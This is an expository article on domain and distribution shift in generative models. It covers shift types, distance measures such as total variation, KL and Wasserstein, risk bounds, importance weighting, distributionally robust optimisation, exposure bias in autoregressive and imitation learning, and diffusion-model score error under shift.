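# Robustness to domain shift in generative models

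## What is domain shift in a generative model?

Domain shift, or distribution shift, is a difference between the probability distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is used on. A model can fit its training data almost perfectly and still fail after such a shift. Researchers developed most of the theory for classifiers, programs that give each input one label from a fixed list. Generative models, which produce text, images, sound and video, have the same problem, and they have others because each output is itself a sample from a distribution.

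A generative model learns a probability distribution from examples and then draws new examples from it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are nearly all autoregressive: they build a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. They rest on the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole sequence into a product of next-token probabilities:

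p(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The identity is exact, and a neural network supplies the factors. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the token that came next in the training text. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) describes generation as a loop in which the model draws a first token, appends it, takes the result as input, and draws the next. Multiplying the factors gives the likelihood of any text, which is the probability the model assigns to it.

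Diffusion models, the dominant method for images and video, instead train a network to predict noise. During training, a fixed procedure mixes a clean image with random noise, in proportions that range from almost all image to almost all noise, and the network learns to predict the noise in the mixture. Generation starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps until an image remains, with a text prompt steering the steps. Predicting the noise amounts to estimating the score function, the gradient of the log density, which points from a noisy image towards more probable ones. The density itself is usually hard to compute, so there is no easy way to tell how probable a generated image was under the model.

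A generative model is trained on one distribution, P, and deployed on another, Q. For a model that answers prompts, each is a distribution over pairs of an input x and a correct output y. Each has two factors, which for P are P(x), how often an input comes up, and P(y | x), which outputs are correct for it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the error under Q as the error under P plus a remainder due to the change. This is true by definition, but whether the remainder is small depends on which factors differ between P and Q.

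### Kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the frequency of different inputs changes, but the correct output for each input stays the same. For example, a model that learned to summarise news articles starts to receive maintenance logs from ships' engineers. Texts that used to be rare are now common, but what makes a good summary of any given text has not changed. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives unfamiliar vocabulary and specialised jargon as the typical cases for language models. An image generator might start to receive prompts for architectural cutaways after years of prompts for holiday photos.

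Conditional shift, which much of the literature calls concept shift, is a change in the correct output for a given input. The same survey gives the example of a word that once signalled a negative opinion but later became slang for something good. The correct image for a prompt can also change. In 2003, "a new phone" meant one with a keypad, but now it means one with a touchscreen. Training on more data from P does not help, because it only reinforces the old answer.

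Label shift is a change in the proportions of the outputs while the distribution of inputs for each output stays the same. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines it as a change in p(y) with p(x | y) constant. Suppose a language model classifies product reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Under P, 80% are favourable. Then the manufacturer ships a faulty batch, and under Q only 20% are, though satisfied and dissatisfied customers each write as they did before. If a review that says only "Well, it arrived" is equally common in both groups, then by Bayes' rule the probability that it is favourable falls from 80% to 20%, and the best label for it changes to unfavourable. Label shift therefore usually changes p(y | x) too, but that change follows from the proportions alone, so someone who knows the new proportions can correct for it.

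A change of support is more drastic. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of cases to which it gives positive probability. An image generator trained only on photographs is outside the support of P when it is asked for a pencil sketch, as is a language model given a script absent from its training text. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual definition of conditional shift fails here. P(y | x) is not determined for inputs that P never produces, so the average difference between old and new correct answers, taken over Q, can take any value. Their alternative pairs each new input mainly with nearby old ones and compares the correct answers within each pair, which requires a meaningful measure of distance between inputs.

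This kind of shift tends to be hard to notice in language models. The last layer of the network gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so the model can produce output for any prompt, whether or not P contained anything like it. The format of the output doesn't show whether the model is extrapolating beyond the data it learned from.

Real cases mix the types of shift. When a customer-service chatbot moves from Ohio to Scotland, customers phrase things differently (covariate shift), the same question has a different answer under local consumer law (conditional shift), and the balance between refunds and repairs changes (label shift). Zhao calls the names "diagnostic language, not guarantees", which seems right, because using one means assuming that some part of the problem has stayed fixed, which has to be checked.

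### What a generator adds

A classifier picks from a short list, and usually one entry is right. A generator faces a vast set of possible outputs, of which many are acceptable and far more are not. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, made the comparison exact. They imagine a classifier that must say whether a given text is valid, tested on an even mixture of valid texts and random errors. Any language model can serve as such a classifier: call a text valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove that

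generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − (valid responses ÷ erroneous responses) − δ

The ratio divides the largest number of valid responses to any prompt by the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt. It is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with questions about birthdays. The term δ measures miscalibration and is normally small after the first phase of training. When both terms are small, a model that cannot reliably tell valid responses from invalid ones will generate errors at a rate at least about twice its rate of misjudgement, even without domain shift.

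The proof also separates the distribution of prompts from the distribution of responses to each prompt, which shows where a shift can occur. Kalai and colleagues assume that training and test prompts come from the same distribution. They call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails, though their theorem does not cover that case. Their example of an out-of-distribution prompt is the question of which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead. A change in the distribution of prompts is the closest equivalent to domain shift in a classifier.

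The distribution the user wants can also differ from the one in the training data, a problem with no real counterpart in classification. For example, someone might ask a language model for a thousand fictional patients to test a Norwegian hospital's software. Every patient may be believable, even if the mix of ages, surnames and illnesses matches the training text rather than Norway. A reviewer who reads the records one by one will find nothing wrong, because the error only shows when the distribution of the whole collection is compared with that of Norwegian patients.

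Training alone can create this kind of gap. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of responses, then optimise the model to produce the kind they prefer. Zhao points out that the optimised model's responses come from a different distribution than the ones people compared. For example, if raters preferred detailed answers because the short ones left things out, optimisation may make answers longer than any the raters judged.

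Finally, a generator's own earlier output becomes its later input. During training, an autoregressive model predicts each token from real text, but in use it predicts from what it has written so far. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Even without it, small errors add up over a long task. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.99 and no error is ever repaired, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half after 69 steps. Exposure bias would reduce that chance further, because the success rate per step would fall as mistakes accumulate.

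Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested for this with a simple task. They gave models a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the openly available models in that experiment, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history to include wrong totals at a rate they controlled. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of inserted errors rose, even in larger models. Because only the history changed, this is good evidence that the errors themselves lowered accuracy. Models that reason at length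 before answering did not show this effect, so this form of shift is not an inevitable result of writing one token at a time.

Diffusion models have a similar weakness. The network trains on real images with noise added, but during generation it works on partly denoised images that it produced itself. *SOAR* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on such images directly. It took one generation step from a noised real image, added noise again, and trained the network to move back toward the real image. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with the same images and 10,000 training iterations, the score on a test of whether pictures combine the requested objects correctly was 0.78, compared with 0.70 for ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy in rendering written words rose from 0.64 to 0.67. The method also gets more training signal from each image, so closing the gap between training and generation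 may not account for the whole gain.

### How far apart are two distributions?

Three measures of distance recur in the literature. Write p and q for the densities of P and Q.

Total variation is the largest disagreement between the two distributions over the probability of any one event A:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all.

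The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average logarithm of the density ratio q(x)/p(x), the probability of a case under Q divided by its probability under P:

KL(Q‖P) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)] dx

KL divergence is measured in nats when it uses natural logarithms. If two models match P and Q perfectly, and both are scored by average negative log-likelihood on data from Q, then KL(Q‖P) is how much worse the model of P does. KL(P‖Q) averages over P instead, and its value can be very different.

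The Wasserstein-2 distance is the cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability around. A plan pairs each draw X from P with a draw Y from Q, and the distance belongs to the cheapest plan:

W₂(P, Q) = √( min E‖X − Y‖² )

Here E is the average over the pairs. Unlike the other two measures, this one needs a notion of distance between individual cases.

Suppose P is N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and Q is N(1,1), the same curve one unit to the right. The curves cross at x = ½, so their probabilities differ most for the event "x is below ½". P gives it probability 0.691 and Q gives it 0.309, so the total variation distance is about 0.38. The log of the density ratio of Q to P is x − ½. Under Q the mean of x is 1, so the average log ratio is ½ and the KL divergence is 0.5 nats. Here the reverse direction gives the same number. The Wasserstein-2 distance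 is 1. Sliding every point one unit to the right gives an average squared displacement of 1, and no other transport plan gives less, because the mean has to move by 1 and the average squared displacement is never less than the square of the average displacement.

The measures agree well enough there, but they can also disagree. For example, P might put all its probability on 0 and Q all of its on 0.001, like two images that differ by an imperceptible change in brightness. The distributions don't overlap, so total variation is 1, its maximum. KL is infinite because P gives probability zero to the only value Q produces. The Wasserstein-2 distance is 0.001. If Q instead puts 99% of its probability on 0 and 1% on 1,000, total variation is 0.01 but the Wasserstein-2 distance is 100.

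| P | Q | Total variation | KL(Q‖P), nats | Wasserstein-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) | N(1,1) | 0.38 | 0.5 | 1 |
| all at 0 | all at 0.001 | 1 | infinite | 0.001 |
| all at 0 | 99% at 0, 1% at 1,000 | 0.01 | infinite (0.01 in reverse) | 100 |

So calling a shift "small" is meaningful only if we specify the distance. For the brightness change, Wasserstein distance is suitably small, while the other two are too large. But Wasserstein distance can also be misleading for text. "The drug is now safe" and "the drug is not safe" differ by one letter, so a distance that counts characters would treat them as close. The choice of distance matters because mathematical guarantees about performance under Q depend on one of these distances, and because all of them are hard to estimate from samples of text.

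### Outside which distribution?

Researchers call a case in-distribution if it comes from P, and out-of-distribution, or OOD, if it comes from a different distribution. Taken literally, this definition is almost uninformative, because even a bell curve centred on 0.0001 differs from one centred on 0. It is also not always possible to tell from a single case which distribution it came from. In the worked example, the two curves are equally high at x = ½, so a draw of exactly ½ is no evidence for either. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal object to the standard definition because, in practice, people who make progress on one sort of OOD data believe they have made it on all sorts. The paper distinguishes four sorts (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions), and Farquhar and Gal ask researchers to state the scope of the shift they studied.

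Stating the scope requires knowing P, which outsiders mostly don't know for large commercial models. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on detecting unusual inputs, lists three obstacles: the training data are proprietary, they are so broad that it is hard to find anything outside them, and training runs through several phases with different data. The last is a problem even for the developer, because a chatbot may have learned first from web pages, then from example conversations, then from ratings of its own answers, and it is not obvious which of these should count as P.

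Without knowing the training distribution P, researchers can badly misjudge a model's robustness to new domains. CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with captions, impressed researchers by recognising sketches and paintings, which earlier models trained on photographs handled poorly. CLIP is not a generator, but it learned from the same sort of web data that generators use. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 images from such a dataset by hand, trained classifiers on most of them and ran these over all 200 million. By a strict count, at least 7.9% of the images, some 16 million, were drawings, paintings or similar renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet, the standard training set of the previous era. An earlier study had already removed near-copies of the test images, but renditions still made up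 at least 6.4% of the images that remained. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on natural images only, it did noticeably worse on renditions, which suggests that much of its apparent robustness came from having seen renditions in training.

When training data are secret, researchers rely on indirect arguments. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that take both images and text, compares its unusual cases with the training sets of open models. It concludes with 95% confidence that the overlap is no more than 5% for at least 90% of those models. It then uses this result as a premise in its argument about closed models. This inference is reasonable if the developers of closed models gathered similar data, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

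The alternative is to make the training distribution P small enough to know what it contains. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no spelling mistakes. A language model trained from scratch on those stories, one character at a time, has been exposed to essentially no typos. The experimenters then misspell a chosen percentage of the words, making one typo in each without changing its length, and this percentage sets the size of the shift. A misspelt word is almost certainly out-of-distribution for that model, though not for a commercial chatbot, since the web is full of typos.

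## What can be guaranteed when deployment data differ from training data?

If we know how far the deployment distribution Q is from the training distribution P, we can put a ceiling on how much worse a model does under Q. Score each case z, an input with its correct output, by a loss ℓ(z) between 0 for a perfect answer and B for the worst possible one. If the model's output is random, ℓ(z) is its average loss on that case. The model's risk, R_P or R_Q, is its average loss under P or Q. Then

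R_Q − R_P = ∫ ℓ(z) [q(z) − p(z)] dz ≤ B ∫ max(q(z) − p(z), 0) dz = B · TV(P, Q)

Cases where q is below p contribute nothing positive to the first integral, so leaving them out cannot lower the total. In the other cases, the loss is at most B. Factoring out B leaves the total variation distance, because the cases where q exceeds p make up the event whose probabilities under P and Q differ most.

For the two bell curves one unit apart, the total variation distance is 0.38, so a model that errs 5% of the time under P errs at most 43% of the time under Q. Without knowing more about the model, nobody can lower the 0.38 limit on the increase in error, because some models reach it. For example, a model that is wrong exactly when x is above ½ has an error rate of 31% under P and 69% under Q.

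Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, use a bound of this kind to argue that step-by-step reasoning in language models works only on problems close to the training data. Their Theorem 3.1 holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples:

R_Q ≤ (average loss on the training examples) + 2B · TV(P, Q) + B √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

The factor of 2 is unnecessary. It comes from an inequality for losses between −B and B, and a loss between 0 and B has half that range.

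The square-root term is a more serious problem. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a model fixed before the sample is drawn, but training picks a model because it does well on the sample. A model that memorises 10,000 training examples and gets everything else wrong has zero training loss, so with P = Q, B = 1 and δ = 0.05 the formula gives an error rate of at most 1.2%. If new inputs rarely repeat old ones, the true rate is close to 100%. Two possible repairs are to measure the loss on examples kept out of training, or to use a larger sampling term that covers every model training might have picked. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) presents a bound of the second type for classifiers, with a separate term for the average difference between the correct answers under P and under Q.

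When P and Q do not overlap, total variation is 1 and the ceiling is at least B, so every model satisfies it. With the extra factor of 2, this already happens at a total variation of ½. The main experiments of Zhao and colleagues train small models on some combinations of letter-scrambling operations and test them on others. Each prompt names its operations, so the training and test prompts never coincide, and total variation is 1 for every unfamiliar combination. The theorem therefore can't explain why some combinations are harder than others. Zhao and colleagues replace total variation with scores for the novelty of the task, its length and its format, which may be sensible measures of difficulty, but the theorem doesn't apply to them. A further theorem, on exponential failure beyond a threshold of novelty, builds in the exponential decline by assuming that each novel element multiplies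 the chance of success by a fixed factor below one. The proof's formula for the threshold also gives zero or a negative number.

More generally, an upper bound on risk can be high enough to allow failure without showing that the model will fail. For example, a correct program for adding whole numbers has zero risk under every distribution of sums, however far Q is from P. Showing that a shift makes a model fail requires a lower bound or an experiment.

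### A distance that depends on the classifier

Total variation counts every difference between P and Q, including differences that could not affect any model under consideration. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, replaced it with a distance that depends on H, the set of classifiers the learner can choose from. For a classifier h in H that gives yes-or-no answers, their bound is

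error_Q(h) ≤ error_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ*

Here error_P(h) is the error rate of h under P, which can be estimated from labelled training data. The term ½ d(P, Q) is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. Estimating it requires inputs from Q but no labels. The term λ* is the smallest value of error_P + error_Q that any single classifier in H achieves, so it is large when no classifier in H has a low error rate under both distributions.

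To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ*. Under Q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h disagrees with h*. The rate of disagreement under Q is at most the rate under P plus ½ d. Under P, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

This distance can be much smaller than total variation. When brightness changes imperceptibly from 0 to 0.001, total variation is 1. But if the classifiers in H can only split the brightness scale at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, each gives both values the same label, so d is 0.

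λ* is the difficult term, because estimating it requires correct answers from Q. Suppose a model has to predict the day the council collects each household's rubbish. P contains the 100 even-numbered houses on a street, Q contains the 100 odd-numbered ones, and each classifier in H splits the street at one house number. In the training data, collection is always on Monday. The classifier that always answers "Monday" makes no training errors, and ½ d is at most 0.01, because any stretch of the street has nearly equal shares of the even and odd houses. Collection on the odd side could still be on Monday or Tuesday, and no amount of data from the even side, even with a complete list of the odd house numbers, would be enough to determine which. λ* is 0 if it is Monday and about 1 if it is Tuesday.

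Zhao's monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* proves a general lower bound on error when deployment includes inputs that never occur in training. Suppose a set A of inputs has probability zero under the training distribution P and positive probability under the deployment distribution Q. Then two versions of the task can agree on all the training data and have opposite correct answers throughout A. Whatever a classifier answers on A, its error rate is at least half of Q(A) in one of the two versions. Unlabelled inputs from Q don't help, because they are the same in both. The argument also works for conditional shift, where the correct answers for given inputs change, when P and Q have the same support, since unlabelled inputs don't show that change.

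This limits a popular remedy, domain-adversarial training, which trains a network's internal representation until a second network cannot distinguish inputs from P and Q. This reduces d, but as Zhao points out, it can increase λ* if the discarded information matters. In the street example, a representation that drops the last digit of the house number would make the two sides almost indistinguishable, but it would also remove the only clue to the collection day. In an alternative called testable learning, the learner receives labelled data from P and unlabelled data from Q, and must either return an accurate classifier or reject the data from Q.

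### Reweighting the training data

Guarantees become possible again under two conditions, which Mohri, in *Advanced Machine Learning*, lists for the problem of correcting a biased sample. The support of Q must lie inside the support of P, and the correct answers must be the same under both. This is covariate shift without new kinds of input. In that case

R_Q = ∫ q(x) ℓ(x) dx = ∫ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(x) dx

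so the risk under Q is an average over P in which each case counts in proportion to its density ratio, w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Shimodaira analysed this correction, importance weighting, in 2000. Its advantage is that it requires no labels from Q.

The drawback is that a few examples can get most of the weight. Suppose 1% of the training data are ships' maintenance logs and the rest are news articles, but logs make up half of the deployment data. Each log then has a weight of 50, and each article a weight of about 0.5. A standard rule of thumb divides the number of examples by the average squared weight under P, which here is about 25. So 10,000 training examples are about as useful as 400 drawn from Q.

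For the bell curves, we can calculate the average squared weight exactly. Let P be N(0,1) and Q be N(d,1), where d is now the size of the shift. The weight is w(x) = exp(dx − d²/2), and its square is exp(2dx − d²). Under P, the average of exp(2dx) is exp(2d²), so the average squared weight is exp(d²).

| Shift d | Total variation | Average squared weight | Effective share of the data | Out of 10,000 examples |
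|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 2.7 | 37% | 3,679 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 54.6 | 1.8% | 183 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 8,103 | 0.01% | about 1 |

Small shifts add up across dimensions. If an image has 900 independent pixel values, each with variance 1, and each mean moves by only 0.1, the average squared weight is exp(900 × 0.01) = exp(9), the same as for a shift of three standard deviations (d = 3).

The problem can also be hard to see in the data. At d = 3, the average squared weight depends mostly on values of x around 6, and P produces a value above 6 about once in a billion draws. A sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain none, so the weights will look much less variable than they are. Capping the largest weights reduces the estimate's variance but biases it towards P. All of this assumes that the density ratio is known, but for text or images it would have to be estimated from samples, which is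 very hard in high dimension.

### Preparing for the worst case

Importance weighting requires knowledge of Q. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) requires only a limit r on how far away Q might be. The developer then picks the model whose worst risk, over all distributions within distance r of the training data, is as small as possible:

minimise over models the maximum of R_Q over all Q with distance(P, Q) ≤ r

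A small r may leave the real Q outside the limit, while a large r sacrifices performance to guard against shifts that don't occur. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, account for both effects in one bound. They measure distance by Wasserstein-1, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. For ordinary training, the bound on the excess loss under Q includes L times the distance from P to Q. For DRO, it includes L times the distance from Q to the nearest distribution within r of P, plus a penalty that grows with r. If Q is 5 units from P and r is 3, the part due to the shift falls from 5L to 2L, so DRO has the better bound if the penalty is below 3L. However, a better upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower loss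 in a particular case.

In much of the earlier theory, the radius r shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, so DRO guards against an unrepresentative sample but not against a real shift, which more data from P won't remove. Li and colleagues therefore set r from outside knowledge. If the size of the shift is known but not its direction, they set r to that size, and DRO has the advantage over an alternative called robust satisficing, which fixes an acceptable level of loss and then makes the loss grow as slowly as possible with distance from P. If the direction is known and the size badly underestimated, robust satisficing can do better. With no information about the shift, there is no principled way to choose the settings for either method.

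The most common objection to DRO is that the worst case may be absurd. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) uses the example of a shop that must order stock before it knows the demand. Suppose the shop loses €1 on each unsold item and €3 on each missed sale. The best order is then the 75th percentile of demand, so if demand rises, an order based on old sales is too small. DRO gives exactly the same order as ordinary training if the distance is Wasserstein-1 and demand has no upper limit. With a radius of 5 items, the worst case is something like a one-in-a-million chance of five million extra customers. That adds about €15 to the expected cost whatever the shop orders, so it gives no reason to order more. If demand is capped, this worst case disappears and the robust order can be larger.

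Cheng and colleagues want distributions that are "adverse but plausible", and they propose building them with generative models, for example by learning a transformation that turns historical data into stressed scenarios. Group DRO instead restricts the worst case to groups within the training data and minimises the risk for the worst-performing group. This is more realistic, but it can't protect a group that is missing from the training data.

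Another approach treats the shift as random instead of assuming the worst case. *Distributionally Robust and Generalizable Inference* (Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann, 2023) reviews both. The worst-case method measures how far a result could move under the most damaging shift, while the random method assesses average robustness and produces a confidence interval that allows for random shifts as well as sampling error.

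The worst-case effect of a shift can be much larger than the typical effect. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 equally common kinds of request, with a 15% error rate on half of them and 5% on the rest, so that 10% of its answers are wrong. Now let each kind become 20% more or less common. If every hard kind becomes more common and every easy kind less common, the error rate rises to 11%. If each kind is instead equally likely to become more or less common, independently of the others, the changes mostly cancel and the error rate typically moves by only about 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of the worst-case change. But independence is a strong assumption. Real shifts often have a common cause, such as a new group of users who bring many hard requests at once, and the change in error rate may then be closer to the worst case.

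### When the model causes the shift

A language model also meets a shift of its own making, because it continues text that it has written itself. Let P now be the distribution of real texts of T tokens, and Q the distribution of texts the model writes. Each probability is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio p/q for a whole text is a sum over tokens. Averaging over real texts gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

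KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ E[ KL( p(· | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ‖ q(· | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ) ]

The sum runs over the T tokens, and E averages over the beginnings of real texts.

If the KL divergence between real text (P) and a model's text (Q) is 0.001 nats per token, then KL(P‖Q) is 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to at most √(KL/2), which is 0.71 here. So if a checker accepts 95% of real texts, it must accept at least 24% of the model's. At 2,000 tokens the limit reaches 1, the largest value total variation can take, so the inequality no longer guarantees anything.

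The per-token errors come from real contexts, as in training, and there is no extra term for exposure bias. The limit of 0.71 already allows for the possibility that the model may behave terribly after its own mistakes. In practice the 0.001 is hard to measure, because it is the model's loss minus the unavoidable uncertainty of the text, which nobody knows exactly.

An older analysis from robotics reached a more pessimistic result. In imitation learning, a learner copies an expert's actions, such as steering a car. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for simple copying worsens with the square of the task's length. If the learner errs with probability ε in situations the expert encounters, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then the extra loss over T steps is at most T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*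 (2020) gives the intuition. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and if the learner never recovers, it can lose 1 at every step from t to T, for a total of T − t + 1. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected loss is about 4.9, compared with 0.1 for a learner that recovers immediately after each error.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed that over T steps a learner's extra loss relative to the expert is at most uTε, where ε is its error rate in the situations it gets itself into and u is the most extra loss a single mistake can cause if the expert then takes over. For fixed u and ε, this bound grows only in proportion to T. To achieve a low error rate in those situations, they introduced an algorithm called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert labels the resulting situations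 with the correct actions, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. In the worst case even DAgger doesn't help, because some mistakes can't be undone.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the square of the length was partly a result of how the learner was trained and analysed. They studied learners trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, with N candidate learners, n demonstrations and a total reward between 0 and R, the shortfall in reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

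8R · log(2N/δ) / n

The length T does not appear in the bound because the log loss on a demonstration depends on the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so training limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the run. A run with no departure does as well as the expert's, and a run with one falls short by at most R. The older analysis started from a per-step error rate and had to multiply it by T to get the same probability.

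If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows in proportion to length. The result is weaker for experts who vary their choices, as writers do, because the shortfall shrinks like 1/√n instead of 1/n. The shortfall still does not depend on T when R is fixed. Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that the shortfall did not grow with the length of the run. The results for text generation were similar but less clear.

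This result requires that the learner use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and that one of the candidates match the expert exactly. The second condition is doubtful for a model of all the text on the web. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when no candidate matches the expert exactly. They measured error by squared Hellinger distance, ∫(√p − √q)², applied to whole sequences. In their examples, the best available model has an error of at most ε², but next-token training picks one whose error is of order ε²T, up to a constant ceiling. Any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has this weakness in the worst case. The training data contain enough information to avoid it, but the known general method is computationally impractical. For a simplified class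 of models, they proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can do much better. Because their examples were constructed to be difficult, they don't show how large the effect is in a real language model.

Experiments can measure more directly how earlier errors affect later steps. If each step succeeded independently 99.9% of the time, the chance of a flawless run would stay above one half for almost 700 steps, ten times as long as at 99%. But in the running-total experiments of Sinha and colleagues, accuracy per step fell when the history contained wrong totals. They scored each update separately, so a model that correctly added the next number to a wrong total got full credit. The fall therefore came from the models, not from the task making errors irreversible.

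Increasing model size largely eliminated the decline in accuracy caused by length alone. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was fully correct, but inserting errors into it still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the context contains, including a pattern of mistakes.

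Models that reason before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had rewarded them for correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the context, and the new reasoning did not refer back to the old answers. The second explanation is consistent with another test, in which removing earlier turns also reduced the effect in models that answer directly. Asking those models to check their own answers did not fully eliminate it. Removing earlier turns is easy when the task is to keep a running total, because only the latest total matters, but a long programming task may depend on a detail from any earlier step.

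## What does a shift do to image and video generators?

A shift can affect an image or video generator in two ways. First, the pictures people need can change without any change in the generator's input to reflect this. If a hospital buys a new scanner, a model trained on scans from the old one will keep producing the old contrast and grain. Second, people can ask for something the training data never contained, while the rule for a correct output stays the same. A video model might have to continue a clip of a ball that rolls faster than any ball in its training data, though the same laws of motion apply. The first problem now has a fairly complete statistical theory for an idealised diffusion model. The evidence on the second comes mainly from experiments on physics, where a simulator can compute the correct video.

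### How a diffusion model turns noise into images

Theoretical work often assumes a particular way of adding noise, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. It starts from a clean case X₀, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, and by time t it has produced

Xₜ = exp(−t/2) · X₀ + √(1 − exp(−t)) · Z

where Z is standard normal noise. At t = 0.01 the image still has 99.5% of its original strength, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. At t = 5 the image is down to 8% and noise dominates. The variance of the noise relative to the squared strength of the image is

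τ = (1 − exp(−t)) / exp(−t) = exp(t) − 1

Let pₜ be the density of Xₜ when X₀ comes from the training distribution P. The score at time t is the gradient of log pₜ. If P contained a single image m, the score at a point x would be

[exp(−t/2) · m − x] / [1 − exp(−t)]

This is an arrow from x towards the faded image, and it is longer when there is less noise. If P contains many images, the score is an average of such arrows, with more weight on images more likely to have produced x. The network learns to estimate this average.

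To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise at a late time T and repeatedly takes a small step of length h:

X ← X + h · [½X + score(X)] + √h · (fresh noise)

With exact scores, infinitely small steps and the right starting distribution, the final images have distribution P. In practice, errors in the score cause errors in the distribution of images. In the theory, the sampler also stops slightly early, at a time t₀ above zero, because the denominator in the formula for a single image shrinks to zero at the end, so the score can grow without limit.

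### The cost of a moving target

How much of the error comes from a shift? Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, studied a model that learns from n samples of P. The deployment distribution Q can be any distribution whose Wasserstein-2 distance from P is at most ε. Adding noise to Q in the same way gives a density qₜ, whose score is the one the model would need. The measure of error is the worst case over Q of

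the average, over times t from t₀ to T, of E‖ŝ(X, t) − ∇log qₜ(X)‖²

Here ŝ is the model's score, and E averages over points X drawn from qₜ and over the training sample. The shift changes both the points where the sampler needs a score and the correct score at those points.

Two distributions can be very close in Wasserstein distance and still have an infinite KL divergence, like the two nearly equal brightness values in the first section. Adding noise to both makes the divergence finite. Suppose P puts all its probability on 0 and Q puts all of its on ε. After noising, both are bell curves with variance τ, and the KL divergence between them is ε²/(2τ). For brightness values of 0 and 0.001, noising at t₀ = 0.01 reduces the divergence from infinity to 0.00005 nats.

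The same quantity is an upper limit for any P and Q at distance ε. The optimal plan for turning P into Q pairs their cases with the smallest possible average squared distance, which is ε². Noising turns each pair into two bell curves whose KL divergence is the pair's original squared distance divided by 2τ, so the average divergence over the pairs is ε²/(2τ). Blending the bell curves into two overall distributions cannot raise the divergence above this average, because it only removes information about which pair a case came from.

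As t increases, the KL divergence between two noised distributions falls at a rate equal to half the average squared difference between their scores. The squared score error integrated from t₀ to T is therefore at most twice the KL divergence at t₀. This bound requires that the model's scores at all noise levels come from noising a single estimated distribution. Ordinary training does not force a network's scores at different noise levels to agree in this way, so the condition may not hold.

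Putting these facts together gives what Luo and colleagues call a comparison principle. Let p̂ be the model's estimate of the noised training density p, both at time t₀, with τ now also taken at t₀. Then

KL(noised Q ‖ p̂) ≤ ε²/τ + log ∫ p(x)² / p̂(x) dx

The first term depends only on the shift, and the second, a divergence related to KL but stricter, depends only on how well the model has learned P. The shift term is ε²/τ instead of ε²/(2τ) because the inequality that separates the two sources of error doubles it.

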